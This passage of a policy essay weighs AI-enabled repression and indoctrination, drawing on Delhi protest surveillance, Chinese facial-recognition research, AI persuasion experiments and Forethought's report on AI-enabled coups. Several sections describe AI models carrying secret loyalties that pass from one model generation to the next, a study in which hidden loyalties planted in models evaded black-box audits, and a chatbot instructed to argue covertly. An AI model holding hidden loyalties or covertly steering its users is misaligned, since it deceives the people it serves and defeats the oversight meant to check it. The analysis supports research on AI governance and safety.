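Arrests can also have the opposite effect. If news of the 50 detentions made people so angry that they would join after seeing only half as many protesters as before, the 50 still free would bring out the next 200, and soon all 9,950 would be on the street. The model cannot show whether fear or anger will be stronger. It also assumes that people can see how large the crowd is and that nobody replaces those arrested.

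Delhi police faced this uncertainty in July 2026. Before a march on India's parliament, they kept an opposition councillor at home, with officers outside from four in the morning. The councillor asked them, "Will the crowd reduce if you stop me?" (Newslaundry, 2026). In the model, the answer depends on how many people were waiting for that councillor.

Early detection also makes it harder for soldiers and police to check a ruler by refusing orders. A soldier may refuse to fire into a crowd, but far fewer officers will refuse to hold one person at home for a day. If such detentions keep the crowd from forming, nobody has to order soldiers to shoot, and the ruler can gain much of the benefit of an automated army without having one.

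### What governments already do

Privacy International's *Global Report on the Authoritarian use of Technology* (2026), published on October 12, collects recent examples of authoritarian uses of facial recognition, phone data extraction, spyware, mass interception of communications, and social media monitoring. The group counts a use as authoritarian if it systematically undermines democratic principles, erodes the rule of law, gives the state significant social and political control, or normalizes surveillance of people and their communities. A use can meet that definition even if it is legal or a democracy is responsible for it. The country cases on facial recognition in the full text, *The ‘Authoritarian Use of Technology’* (2026), come from Brazil, Israel and the occupied Palestinian territories, and the United Kingdom.

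Privacy International finds that these tools have a "chilling effect": fear of reprisal spreads from the people under surveillance to whole communities. In the example above, this fear would make people wait until more others had joined before joining themselves. A collection of cases can show that many kinds of government use such tools, but not how often they use them or how much longer rulers stay in power as a result. All five technologies help officers collect information or identify people, but none replaces the officer who makes the arrest.

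### Delhi, July to October 2026

India offers an unusually detailed recent example because its press and courts have documented much of the police operation. In June 2026, students began a sit-in at Jantar Mantar, Delhi's best-known protest site, over a leak of the national medical entrance exam. They rallied behind the Cockroach Janta Party, whose name mocked both the governing Bharatiya Janata Party and the chief justice's comparison of jobless young people to cockroaches.

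BOOM's *Smile, You're At A Protest* (2026) reports that police brought a van with live facial recognition and eight cameras on a mast, as well as smart glasses that could check faces against more than 10,000 profiles stored on an officer's phone. When a Reuters reporter walked past the van, a screen inside showed his face in a green box with a match score beside it, according to Dawn's *Modi faces challenge from activists over surveillance at India youth protest* (2026).

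Police told India's Supreme Court that they were looking only for people with criminal records and had identified 2,873 of them at the protest site between July 20 and 26, as Roy reported in *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests*. To find those people, the facial recognition system had to scan everyone else too.

Despite the surveillance, the sit-in lasted 36 days, and the education minister resigned. Police could identify many of the people at Jantar Mantar, but only after the crowd had formed.

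Police acted earlier before the next big protest, called for October 10 to demand the resignation of the chief election commissioner. Sinha (2026) describes the operation in *Guilty Until Proven Peaceful Under India’s Preemptive Policing Crackdown*, an opinion article that draws on Indian news reports. Intelligence units tracked at least 200 groups on WhatsApp, Telegram and Instagram and listed about 500 people as organizers. Police phoned people and visited their homes to warn them against coming. They arrested leaders before dawn, took others off trains and arriving flights, and detained more than 5,000 people in all. In *How police are trying to stop protesters from reaching Delhi*, Mehrotra and Rout (2026) report that students and activists in Delhi and four other states described similar pressure, including calls to their families.

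It is less clear how much facial recognition contributed to these stops. The Pioneer's *Police step up watch ahead of October 10 protest* (2026) provides the closest link. Unnamed officials said police stations had orders to watch about 2,800 people whom the system had flagged as having criminal records, and to find out whether any were heading for the protest. The list probably came from the July scans, since the number is so close to 2,873. But the other orders, to check bus bookings and to ask landlords and college heads to discourage students from going, required no AI. Officers also checked hotel registers, according to Hindustan Times' *Deployment, detention, surveillance* (2026).

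*In Modi’s India, somebody is always watching* (Inzamam and Kar, 2026) reports a more direct allegation from one student, who said that police at metro stations during the summer protests picked out students they had seen in footage, recognizing them by their bags or masks. If this is true, the officers may have recognized the students without software. Delhi police said after the July protests that they had not "restricted anyone’s freedom through the use of facial recognition technology".

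There is strong evidence that police scanned the July crowd and detained thousands of people around the October protest. The claim that police used the scans to decide whom to watch depends on statements from unnamed officials, and none of these accounts links a particular detention to a face match.

Police admitted in court that they had acted on what a man might do. He told the Delhi High Court (2026) in August that he could not leave a friend's home. Lawyers for the police replied that he was not under arrest, but that the police feared he might go to Jantar Mantar to protest.

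In the October operation, police kept protesters away from Jantar Mantar by using the lists, closing train stations and deploying more than 35,000 security personnel, about seven for every person they detained. A government that needs so many people to stop one protest still depends on their obedience, so the Delhi case supports the argument about coordination much better than the argument about refusal.

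### Tools with legitimate uses

Many people support these tools for other purposes. A June 2022 Delhi police order authorized facial recognition for tracing missing children, identifying unclaimed bodies and investigating serious crime. In *Facial recognition units deployed at CJP protest site* (Mehrotra, 2026), police sources say the July cameras were there to keep wanted criminals from exploiting the protest. Amodei does not oppose autonomous weapons outright, because he says drones have been key to the defense of Ukraine. Banning whole technologies would sacrifice these benefits and would probably win little support in any legislature.

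Rules that limit the uses of facial recognition but not the technology itself can fail. Delhi's 2022 order was supposed to limit uses this way. As BOOM notes, it did not list protests among its purposes, and police scanned one anyway. India has no statute on police facial recognition that could have stopped them.

"People with criminal records" is also a looser category than it sounds. In an earlier article, *India's CJP Protests Meet Internet Shutdowns and Pervasive Surveillance* (2026), Sinha reports that official counts of records in the police database have ranged from 20,000 to more than 350,000. Earlier investigations had found a category of "rabble-rousers and miscreants" that police filled with images from previous demonstrations. Someone could therefore enter the database by attending one protest and trigger an alert at the next. A limit on uses would have to control who goes into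 the database as well as where police may point the cameras, and a court would have to be able to enforce it. Aishe Ghosh, a student activist, has asked the Delhi High Court to order such guidelines and the destruction of the data from the July protest. Privacy International goes further and argues that some technologies are too intrusive by design for anyone to use.

The arguments from refusal and coordination also call for different limits. If the danger is that rulers will no longer need people, the law should keep people involved in the use of force, for example by requiring many officers to approve any armed drone operation. Amodei suggests that branches of government other than the executive might oversee such weapons directly. If the danger is early detection, the law should restrict data collection and identification, because police can detain 50 people without automation once they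 have identified them. In Delhi, for example, requiring a human officer to make every arrest would have changed nothing.

### Splits at the top

Even a ruler with an automated army would need some people to run it, and they could turn on the ruler or on one another. In 2019 the armies of Algeria and Sudan abandoned their rulers during mass protests, while Venezuela's stayed loyal. Good Authority lists several influences on whether armies stay loyal, including officers' material interests, offers of immunity for past abuses, and what officers expect their colleagues to do. Automation would not remove any of these influences. It might make the remaining insiders more dangerous to the ruler, since a few people with access to the system could use it against him or her. The research group Forethought has examined this possibility in a report on AI-enabled coups.

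But officers who wait to see what their colleagues will do are in much the same position as the protesters in the example. A ruler can also stop them by finding the first few, and a few hundred senior officers are easier to watch than a whole population. Officers in Algeria and Sudan could also see from the crowds in the streets that their ruler was in trouble. If early detection keeps crowds from forming, officers have less reason to think the ruler is about to fall and more reason to stay loyal.

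A split may also leave power as concentrated as before. The Sudanese generals who removed Omar al-Bashir in 2019 agreed to share power with civilians, then took it back in a coup in 2021.

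## The case for limiting who controls powerful AI instead

A third answer is to limit who controls the AI that a ruler would need for both indoctrination and repression. Some supporters want to stop any single leader or company from controlling the most capable systems. Amodei wants democracies to forbid both mass surveillance and mass propaganda, and to keep advanced chips away from China's government. None of these writers set out to say which defense should come first, so this answer is also reconstructed from their proposals.

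### One model for both jobs

A limit on face recognition doesn't affect chatbots, because a system that matches faces can't discuss an election. But a general-purpose language model can work on almost any text. A ministry could run one copy as a public assistant, with a system prompt telling it to defend the government's record, and another copy on intercepted messages, with an instruction to list the writers who seem disloyal.

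The same AI system could also be used for both indoctrination and repression. Amodei expects future propaganda to come from a personal AI agent that collects information about its user over years and uses it to shape their opinions. The agent would also hold a detailed record of what its user thinks, which the police might want.

If the same AI model can be used for both indoctrination and repression, rules about whom it serves could limit both. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, proposes that government AI serve an institution's official purpose and not a person or party. It also proposes that models be truthful with the people they talk to, even when someone else gives the orders, and that those people be able to read the document that sets out how the model should behave. A model that followed these rules would refuse to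 slant its answers for a ruler or to list the ruler's critics.

These rules would not affect repression that doesn't need a general-purpose model, such as Moscow's metro cameras or Henan's health codes. Further training can also remove the rules, so they are only as reliable as the limits on who can change the model. Forethought notes that technical staff at AI companies often retrain models in their research.

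### How a few people could gain control

Forethought is concerned with AI that outperforms top human experts at weapons design, hacking, strategy and persuasion. In April 2025, it thought such AI was still some way off. It estimates that by 2030, AI companies could probably run millions or billions of copies of such a system. Whoever commanded them would no longer need the soldiers, officials and workers who even dictators now depend on.

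The most direct way to gain that position is to replace staff openly with AI that obeys one leader. Forethought imagines a popular president who orders the whole executive branch to adopt AI that puts presidential directives first, with only minimal checks for legality. Some officials resign in protest, but the president goes ahead and the courts allow it. Such AI could help with surveillance, censorship, propaganda and the targeting of opponents. It would also let a leader fully use legal powers that governments now neglect for lack of staff, for example by enforcing laws strictly only against opponents.

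In the 2025 AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says that current US law might allow military robots that simply obey the president as commander in chief.

An AI system's loyalty could also be secret, so that it appears to serve its institution while working for someone else. Forethought worries most about the heads of AI companies. A chief executive who had replaced the company's engineers with obedient AI could order it to build a secret loyalty into the company's next models. Those models would build the same loyalty into their successors, and the armed forces might eventually buy some. Davidson told AXRP that secret control of 10% of an army's AI systems might be enough for a coup if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

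Even if governments and armies use little AI, a few people could gain exclusive access to the best systems. Rising costs may leave fewer developers, and governments may merge the remaining projects for security. Executives or officials could keep the strongest models for themselves. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state with sole access to a huge AI workforce wins landslide elections through targeted messages, watches the population, and prosecutes opponents selectively. Limiting only one of these uses would leave the leader free to rely on the others.

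### Rules, audits, shared access and several suppliers

Forethought would put rules into contracts between AI companies and governments, and into the documents that companies train their models to follow. The rules would require AI to obey the law and refuse to help build hidden loyalties into AI systems. They would also bar any one person from commanding enough military AI to stage a coup. More tentatively, Forethought suggests that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, which would leave any uprising to human soldiers, who could still refuse orders.

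An AI's duty to obey the law protects people much less where the ruler writes the law. In China, a law-abiding assistant must already follow "socialist core values".

Forethought wants auditors to look for hidden loyalties by examining a model's internal workings, training data and training code, because questioning the model may reveal little. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted a hidden loyalty to a politician in open models. They found that outside tests mostly missed it, while checks of the training data could find it.

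Shared access would stop one leader from having much better AI than everyone else. Forethought recommends different degrees of sharing for different abilities.

| What the AI can do | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Military research | Few people, with several government bodies overseeing them |
| Hacking | At first only those who secure critical systems |
| AI research | Company employees and auditors |
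| Strategy and general office work | The public where possible, and otherwise groups such as auditors, all political parties and foreign governments |

Governments would also buy military AI from several suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's products could not give someone control of the whole army. The suppliers would have to be independent in practice, which they would not be if they all used one developer's AI to design their systems. Forethought therefore advises against merging all AI development into one national project unless other risks make it necessary.

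Having several suppliers protects against a disloyal company, but not against a president who wants personal control. In a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described a scenario in which competing companies all sell the government systems loyal to the head of state. She also warned that some remedies may only shift power from one group to another. A well-meaning company might secretly build in a way to shut down its systems if a government abused them, and an audit for hidden loyalties would remove that safeguard too. Government oversight of AI companies makes a company coup harder but makes it easier for officials to abuse their position.

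### Losing power gradually

Hadshar puts less weight on sudden seizures of power than Davidson does. She told 80,000 Hours that she first wrote her problem profile about coups. She broadened it partly because she had come to care more about other routes to concentrated power and partly because she thought the word "coups" would provoke political fights.

One of these routes is economic. If AI does most of the work and supplies most of the government's revenue, the government no longer depends on citizens' labor or taxes, and strikes put less pressure on it. Hadshar compares this to states that depend on oil revenue. By her rough figures, oil supplies about 30% of Norway's revenue and 70% of the Gulf states', and she expects AI eventually to supply nearly all government revenue. Limits on indoctrination and surveillance would not restore citizens' economic leverage, so a government in that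 position could ignore them even if they were well informed and nobody watched them.

The other route is a gradual loss of public understanding. Hadshar expects events to move so fast that people will need AI to decide what deserves their attention. Biased systems could then mislead journalists and judges, who she thinks may be more important checks on power than the general public. Elections might continue while a small group made the main decisions about foreign policy and investment without most voters noticing.

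When asked what to work on first, Hadshar leaned toward protecting public understanding, because it would help against both seizures of power and economic concentration. But she said it was right to be "really uncertain" for now. In her profile, she writes that interference with public understanding probably would not lead to extreme concentration of power by itself.

This comes close to putting assistants first, but she mainly wants to add new tools and spread access to them. She favors AI for fact-checking and forecasting, and wants legislatures, courts and investigative journalists to have the best models. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that the gradual loss of understanding may matter more if AI progress is slow, because very fast progress would leave too little time for anyone to gain much power that way. Some kinds of sudden seizures of power, such as a company secretly building a robot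 army, become likely only if progress is very fast.

### Amodei's red lines and the chip argument

Amodei thinks democracies should use AI for national defense in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic opponents. He draws red lines against using AI for domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda because he considers both entirely illegitimate.

He wants strategic advice from AI, like autonomous weapons, to be handled with caution and oversight instead of banned, because democracies may need both technologies to defend themselves. A "virtual Bismarck", for example, could help a democracy with diplomacy and military planning. This leaves a gap, since he also expects that a ruler could use this advice to improve surveillance and propaganda.

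Amodei hopes that bans within democracies would set a precedent for an international taboo. In some cases, he would treat mass surveillance or propaganda that uses powerful AI as a crime against humanity.

A taboo is unlikely to stop a government that rejects it, so Amodei also opposes selling chips, chip-making tools or datacenters to the Chinese Communist Party. He thinks this may be the most important single step available. Chips are the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI, he argues, and China is several years behind the United States in mass-producing the best ones. He expects those years to be the critical period for building powerful AI. Whoever leads then could use its AI to design the next generation and pull further ahead. The surveillance and propaganda he fears most would both need powerful AI, so a shortage of chips would limit both.

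Chip controls would do much less against current methods, which do not need highly capable models. China already has the cameras and the assistants. Companies from democracies have also helped build large datacenters in less democratic countries, whose governments could seize them. Amodei considers seizure a smaller danger because most of those countries do not develop leading models.

The blogger Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agrees with Amodei about keeping chips from China but doubts that such an adversarial approach will end well. He worries less that AI favors autocracies than that it weakens democracy everywhere, because states would no longer need their people's work and cooperation. If he is right, keeping chips from China would do little to protect people in the countries that have them.

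### Delay, proliferation and rival powers

Limits on control may come too late. Delhi's police and China's chatbot companies already use the tools that the other two defenses would limit, while many of Forethought's rules concern AI that did not exist when it wrote them. Forethought admits that good rules may not be ready in time, because dangerous abilities could arrive quickly and strict rules could be costly. But it says companies can already change the documents that guide their models and write limits into government contracts. A government cannot change a contract's terms on its own, although it may be able to find a less demanding supplier.

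A determined leader could remove many of these safeguards, but Forethought argues that they would stop many opportunists, who would try to seize power only if they saw an easy chance. The safeguards are therefore most useful before a would-be ruler has much control, and Forethought designed them mainly for democracies.

Another problem with sharing access is that it can spread the tools of repression. Forethought argues that the risk of a coup is very high if only one actor has a dangerous ability, but that if everyone has it, terrorists and foreign adversaries can use it too. As a compromise, it proposes sharing dangerous abilities with several trusted bodies and having several parties monitor their use.

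This compromise works better for weapons research than for reading messages. Forethought would make general office skills public where possible, because it thinks they are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But a model that can sort a company's email can also search intercepted messages for critics. Developers can reduce this risk by running models only on their own servers, where they can detect some misuse and cut off access. They can do neither once a government has its own copy of the weights.

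Competition between countries might not protect the people inside them. Amodei describes a world like Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which several powers have strong AI and none can conquer the others. Each could still repress its own population, which would have no powerful AI to defend itself. He wants the United States and its democratic allies to gain enough of a lead to contain autocracies and limit their abuses. That conflicts with Forethought's aim of spreading power, since it would give one alliance most of the world's powerful AI and rely on domestic limits to prevent abuse.

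Hadshar thinks rivalry between powers offers some protection. She told 80,000 Hours that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union fell partly because other powers conquered or outcompeted them, while a single world power would face no such pressure. Qureshi, who interviewed her, reports that Hadshar is skeptical of putting all AI development in one institution. Hadshar prefers an international body that hires several competing developers, modeled on the satellite organization Intelsat.

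Rivalry of this kind might shorten a dictatorship, but people living under it could wait decades for it to end. Protecting them sooner would also require spreading control over AI within each country, among legislators, courts, journalists and companies. Democracies can still do this, but where the legislature and courts already follow the ruler, giving them better AI would mostly strengthen the ruler.

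## Which does more to keep a ruler in power: evidence on persuasion and on surveillance

Indoctrination helps a ruler only if AI assistants change people's minds, and automated repression helps only if it keeps people from acting against the ruler. Researchers have tested both effects, but on different populations and with different measures of success. The main experiments on AI persuasion took place in Britain and the United States, where participants could also read whatever they liked. The main study of AI surveillance uses Chinese police contracts and news reports of unrest.

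### A single conversation

AI can already change minds better than skilled people can, at least in a single typed conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI model, without being told which, and then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

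AI moved opinion about 13 points further than the control conversation. Ordinary people recruited online moved it 4.7 points, professional canvassers 6.9, and elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, 8.3. The debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. After more coaching, including practice against the AI that had beaten them, they reached 9.7. Of the participants who initially opposed a proposal and talked with AI, 48% ended up supporting it.

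The AI's advantage came mostly from volume. It wrote replies of almost 300 words in less than a second and made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 claims and persuaded people no better than the debaters did. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when a partner was making things up. A ruler with a bad record could probably use such a system almost as effectively as one with a good record.

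AI also affected what people did. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, while canvassers from a professional fundraising firm raised it by 7 pence. But participants had at most £1 at stake, which is little compared with the risk of joining a protest.

Most of these effects had faded when the team contacted participants again five to ten months later. AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to detect. The effect on donations had disappeared.

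In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found that the models persuaded better than standard campaign advertisements. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that conversations with AI made people less confident in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, but found no sign that AI could make people more confident. This effect would be more useful to a ruler who wants critics to doubt themselves than to one who wants devoted followers.

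### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all these experiments, the researchers made sure that a persuasive conversation took place, but in everyday use it might never happen. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and paid 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, they told the chatbot to argue covertly against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other participants kept the unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

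Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), while one open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on the policy, the covert argument would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 1-point estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

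One reason is that the argument seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations and never mentioned it to 40% of participants, even though the team added economic news and suggested topics after the first five weeks to create more openings. But this does not explain the whole difference. Participants who heard the argument moved by an estimated 0.068 standard deviations, still far less than after the open conversation. Those whose usual topics gave the chatbot many openings heard it more than twice as often as those whose topics gave few, yet they were no more persuaded. The covert passages were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

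Participants rated the covertly persuasive chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that tried this could lose customers, but a ruler who had blocked competing assistants would face less risk of losing users.

A smaller test in the same study is closer to how a ruler's chatbot might work. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. It gave some of them a favorable view of social media and others a balanced one. The favorable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. A student who asks the national chatbot whether an election was fair is in a similar position, because she has raised the subject herself and wants an answer.

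People raise political subjects with assistants, but not very often. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, when 5.75% of American conversations with its assistant, Claude, touched on politics, policy or social issues. At that rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would touch on these subjects about 30 times a year. But people who already follow politics probably have most of these conversations, and their views are the hardest to change.

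### What the experiments leave open

The case for limiting assistants first is about years of exposure in a country where other sources repeat the same account or are hard to reach, and none of these experiments tested conditions close to those.

The fading that Hackenburg and colleagues observed could have two causes, which the experiment cannot separate. Participants may have forgotten what they read, or they may have gone back to news and friends that contradicted it. If they forgot, a ruler's assistant would have to keep repeating itself, which it could easily do. If other sources changed their minds back, the effect might last much longer in a country without those sources.

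The eight-week result is just as hard to extend. If opinion moved by 0.034 standard deviations every eight weeks and never moved back, it would move by about 1.1 standard deviations in five years, three times the effect of the open conversation. If the effect stopped growing after eight weeks, it would stay at 0.034. Weekly surveys during the experiment showed no clear growth, which favors the lower figure, but the weekly effects were so small that slow growth would have been hard to detect.

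The experiments also tested only arguments and favorable descriptions, so they don't measure the effect of leaving information out. If an assistant never mentions a corruption case, its users have nothing to disagree with or recognize as biased. Velez and colleagues introduced slant on only one policy issue, while a ruler could slant answers about the economy, the courts and foreign affairs at once.

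However, people who live under censorship may be harder to persuade than the participants in these experiments, because they already distrust official sources. In the interview *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, the political scientist Rory Truex recalls his unpublished research on the *People's Daily*. His impression was that Chinese readers know the newspaper favors the government and can allow for that.

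Truex interviewed two other China scholars, Jennifer Pan of Stanford and Molly Roberts, whose research on blocked and slow websites came up earlier. Pan doubts that the experimental effects will carry over to real elections, because many parties will use AI to compete for voters' limited attention. That reason doesn't hold if one government controls every popular assistant, so her doubt applies mainly to countries with open competition. Roberts compares today's reliance on a few models to the era when most people watched a few television channels, which governments could easily co-opt. Pan agrees that whoever controls such models would have "a lot of sway".

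### Students who did not look

The best experiment on people who live with censorship predates modern chatbots. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) studied well over a thousand university students in Beijing between 2015 and 2017. They gave a randomly chosen group of these students 18 months of free access to software for reaching websites the Chinese government blocks.

Access to software for bypassing censorship changed little by itself. Nearly half of the students never used it, and those who did spent almost no time on blocked news sites. According to SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from a Stanford research center, fewer than 5% of the students without extra encouragement used the software to read foreign news.

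The researchers encouraged some students to read blocked sites, first with newsletters about foreign websites and then with news quizzes that paid small prizes. These students' average time on the Chinese edition of *The New York Times* rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week, and they kept reading blocked sites after the four months of encouragement ended. Those who had started reading because of the encouragement reported 21.3% less trust in the government and rated its economic and political performance more than a point lower on a ten-point scale. They were also 64% more likely to plan graduate study abroad, but no more likely to plan to protest.

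The results support one part of the case for limiting assistants first. Rival sources may do little good if people have no habit of using them, so a ruler does not need to make them impossible to reach. The student with the national chatbot may never look for a second opinion, even if one is free.

Chen and Yang's results also count against the claim that a limit on indoctrination would come too late once beliefs had changed. These students had grown up with censorship, yet a few minutes of foreign news a week changed their opinions within 18 months. In a 2018 draft of the paper, Chen and Yang simulated giving free access to many more students. They estimated that access alone would not spread censored news through the student population, because most students would not look for it and those who did told few others. If every student also received the encouragement, the news would reach all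 of them. An AI assistant might prevent such a recovery if it replaced foreign news altogether or taught people to distrust it, but this is untested.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The effects of surveillance are harder to test because governments don't assign police technology at random. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) uses the weather as a partial substitute for random assignment.

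"AI-tocracy" compares 9,267 episodes of local unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, identified from a database of news coverage, with almost three million government purchasing contracts. Police bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest in their area. Simply comparing unrest in places with more and less facial recognition is therefore misleading. If police buy the technology where people protest most, those places may still have the most unrest even if the technology reduces it.

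The researchers therefore looked for something that affects unrest but police cannot control. They used a statistical procedure to find combinations of weather conditions, such as thunder, rain and visibility, that predicted local unrest on days when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. They then tested whether the same weather led to less unrest where police already had more facial recognition.

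Police AI weakened the effect of weather on unrest. Where police had an average amount of AI, weather one standard deviation more favorable to unrest raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where they had one standard deviation more AI than average, the same weather raised it by 0.69, a quarter less. Increasing both AI and high-resolution cameras by a similar amount cut the weather's effect by about half. Cameras without the software did not reduce unrest, so the ability to identify people seems to matter more than the feeling of being filmed.

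The one-quarter figure is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from almost no reduction to about half. Beraja and colleagues cannot rule out that police who bought AI changed their methods in other ways at the same time. But AI bought by public bodies outside the security services, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect on unrest, which makes it less likely that the result merely reflects better-run local governments buying more technology.

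The study is also relevant to the argument that automation frees rulers from depending on people who might refuse orders. A year after police departments bought facial recognition, they were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new hires worked at desks instead of on patrol. AI was apparently replacing some police labor, though not yet the soldiers a ruler would need to put down an uprising.

In Dizikes's *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges* (2023), an article by MIT's news office, Beraja describes the technology as "effective in chilling unrest". This is a narrower claim than saying it keeps the Communist Party in power. Only about a quarter of the events were protests, and the rest were public demands and threats, such as to boycott. The researchers do not think China's stability comes mainly from AI.

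### The calibration dilemma

Anastasopoulos and Lian doubt that AI can ever give rulers reliable control over a whole population. A system that scores people for risk must either miss real opponents or flag many harmless people, who may turn against the government when it punishes them. They call this the calibration dilemma.

They give three reasons why better AI will not remove it. First, real dissidents are rare. Second, people adapt to surveillance by inventing new slang or leaving their phones at home, so the system's training data goes out of date. Third, local officials distort the data, hiding unrest when their superiors demand calm and exaggerating threats when they demand vigilance.

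This is compatible with the Chinese results, because the dilemma concerns scoring people, while facial recognition mainly identifies them.

Even for scoring, the rarity of dissidents is less of an obstacle than Anastasopoulos and Lian suggest. In their example of a million people and ten real threats, a single 99% accurate check flags about 10,000 harmless people. If a second, equally accurate check covers only those flagged, and its errors are independent of the first check's, about 100 harmless people remain flagged. A third such check leaves about one.

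The table compares this with a case in which 2,000 of the 10,000 harmless people look suspicious to every check.

| Number of checks | Real threats still flagged | Harmless people still flagged if errors are unrelated | Share of flags that are correct | Harmless people still flagged if 2,000 fool every check | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.1% |
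| 2 | 9.8 | 100 | 9% | 2,080 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 9.7 | 1 | 91% | 2,001 | 0.5% |

Extra checks used to take a lot of officers' time. If an officer needs an hour to review each person's file, 10,000 files take about five years of full-time work. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect such human reviews to create a backlog that cancels out the speed of automation. But a language model could read the messages, travel records and contacts of all 10,000 people at little cost. Officers would then need to review only the 100 or so people who remained.

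It is hard to make the checks' errors unrelated. A journalist who writes about protests but does not organize them often calls activists, mentions demonstrations in her messages, and appears on camera at every march. Checks of her calls, messages and movements would all flag her because she covers protests. Running the same model three times would help even less, because it would probably repeat its mistakes. Even if only 100 of the 10,000 harmless people were like the journalist, all three checks would flag about 101 harmless people, and only about 9% of those flagged would be correctly identified.

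Every check can also miss a real threat, such as an organizer who produces little evidence of any kind because she leaves her phone at home and meets people in person. Censorship can make checks fail together if they are built on the same censored data. Roberts describes an argument by Eddie Yang, a researcher at Purdue University, that AI trained on censored text has too few examples of sensitive speech to learn to recognize it well. Such AI may fail when the government needs it most, in a crisis when people suddenly say what they had kept to themselves.

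More processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events if a state also has several different kinds of evidence about each person, although Anastasopoulos and Lian claim that no amount can. The range of data a state collects is therefore at least as important as the quality of its AI.

Many rulers may not need such accuracy. Pan told Truex that Chinese officials will accept many false positives to avoid missing one real threat. She thinks backlash depends on how much of the population suffers. In the example, a single check wrongly flags only 1% of people, and many of the others may like surveillance because they believe it reduces crime. Roberts adds that more accurate surveillance could provoke less backlash and so make the system stronger.

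### Protests that surveillance did not stop

Anastasopoulos and Lian support their argument with cases in which surveillance angered people or failed to keep them at home. China's covid health codes did both. A green, yellow or red code on a person's phone determined whether they could travel or enter public places. Errors forced some people to quarantine, often without an explanation or a workable way to appeal. Officials in Henan also reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop a protest. This was deliberate rather than a false positive, but it showed people that officials could use the codes against anyone.

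In November 2022, White Paper protesters in several Chinese cities held up blank sheets to show their anger at covid lockdowns without writing anything police could object to. On December 7, the government announced its broadest easing of covid rules since the pandemic began. It also detained or pressured some of the protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian call such swings between tightening and loosening "threshold whiplash".

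The White Paper protests are good evidence that even a state with very extensive surveillance can fail to prevent protests in many cities at once. They are weaker evidence that false positives cause revolts. Pan attributes the backlash to the lockdowns, which disrupted daily life for a large share of the population, and a perfectly accurate health code would still have enforced those lockdowns.

In Iran, surveillance failed on a much larger scale. After protests that began in 2022, the government installed AI cameras to detect women who broke the compulsory dress code, but many women kept defying it. In January 2026, millions of people across all 31 provinces joined the largest protests since 1979. Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that the government survived through extreme violence, including the use of live ammunition and foreign militias.

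The number of deaths is disputed. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that it may have exceeded 30,000. Ilves (2026), in the Alhurra newsletter *After Six Months*, reports that security forces killed thousands of protesters in two days. Novak notes in *Six Months After Iran’s January 2026 Protests, Questions Over the Death Toll* (2026) that the toll was still uncertain in July.

Iran's government survived because enough armed men obeyed orders to kill. A fully automated force would make such obedience unnecessary. A limit on cameras would not have prevented the killing, so the case supports limits on automated weapons more strongly than limits on facial recognition. It is also an imperfect test of surveillance, because a system that detects uncovered hair is not designed to find the organizers of an uprising.

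Iran's government kept pursuing protesters long after the January protests ended. In September, its police chief said that 6,000 people had been arrested, according to Anadolu Agency's *Iran police chief says 6,000 people arrested so far over January protests* (2026). A month later, Reuters' *Iran’s wartime hunt for protesters at home and abroad* (2026) described the continuing search as the start of a new era of repression. The arrest figure does not show how police found these people. But surveillance that fails to stop a protest can still help punish those who joined it, as it did in China after the White Paper protests, which may discourage future protests.

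Cases like these make surveillance look weaker than it is, because protests that cameras fail to stop make the news, while those they prevent leave almost no trace. The comparison based on weather is a better guide to what police AI does in an ordinary quarter, though the uprisings better show what happens when millions of people are angry at the same time.

### Comparing changed opinions with prevented protests

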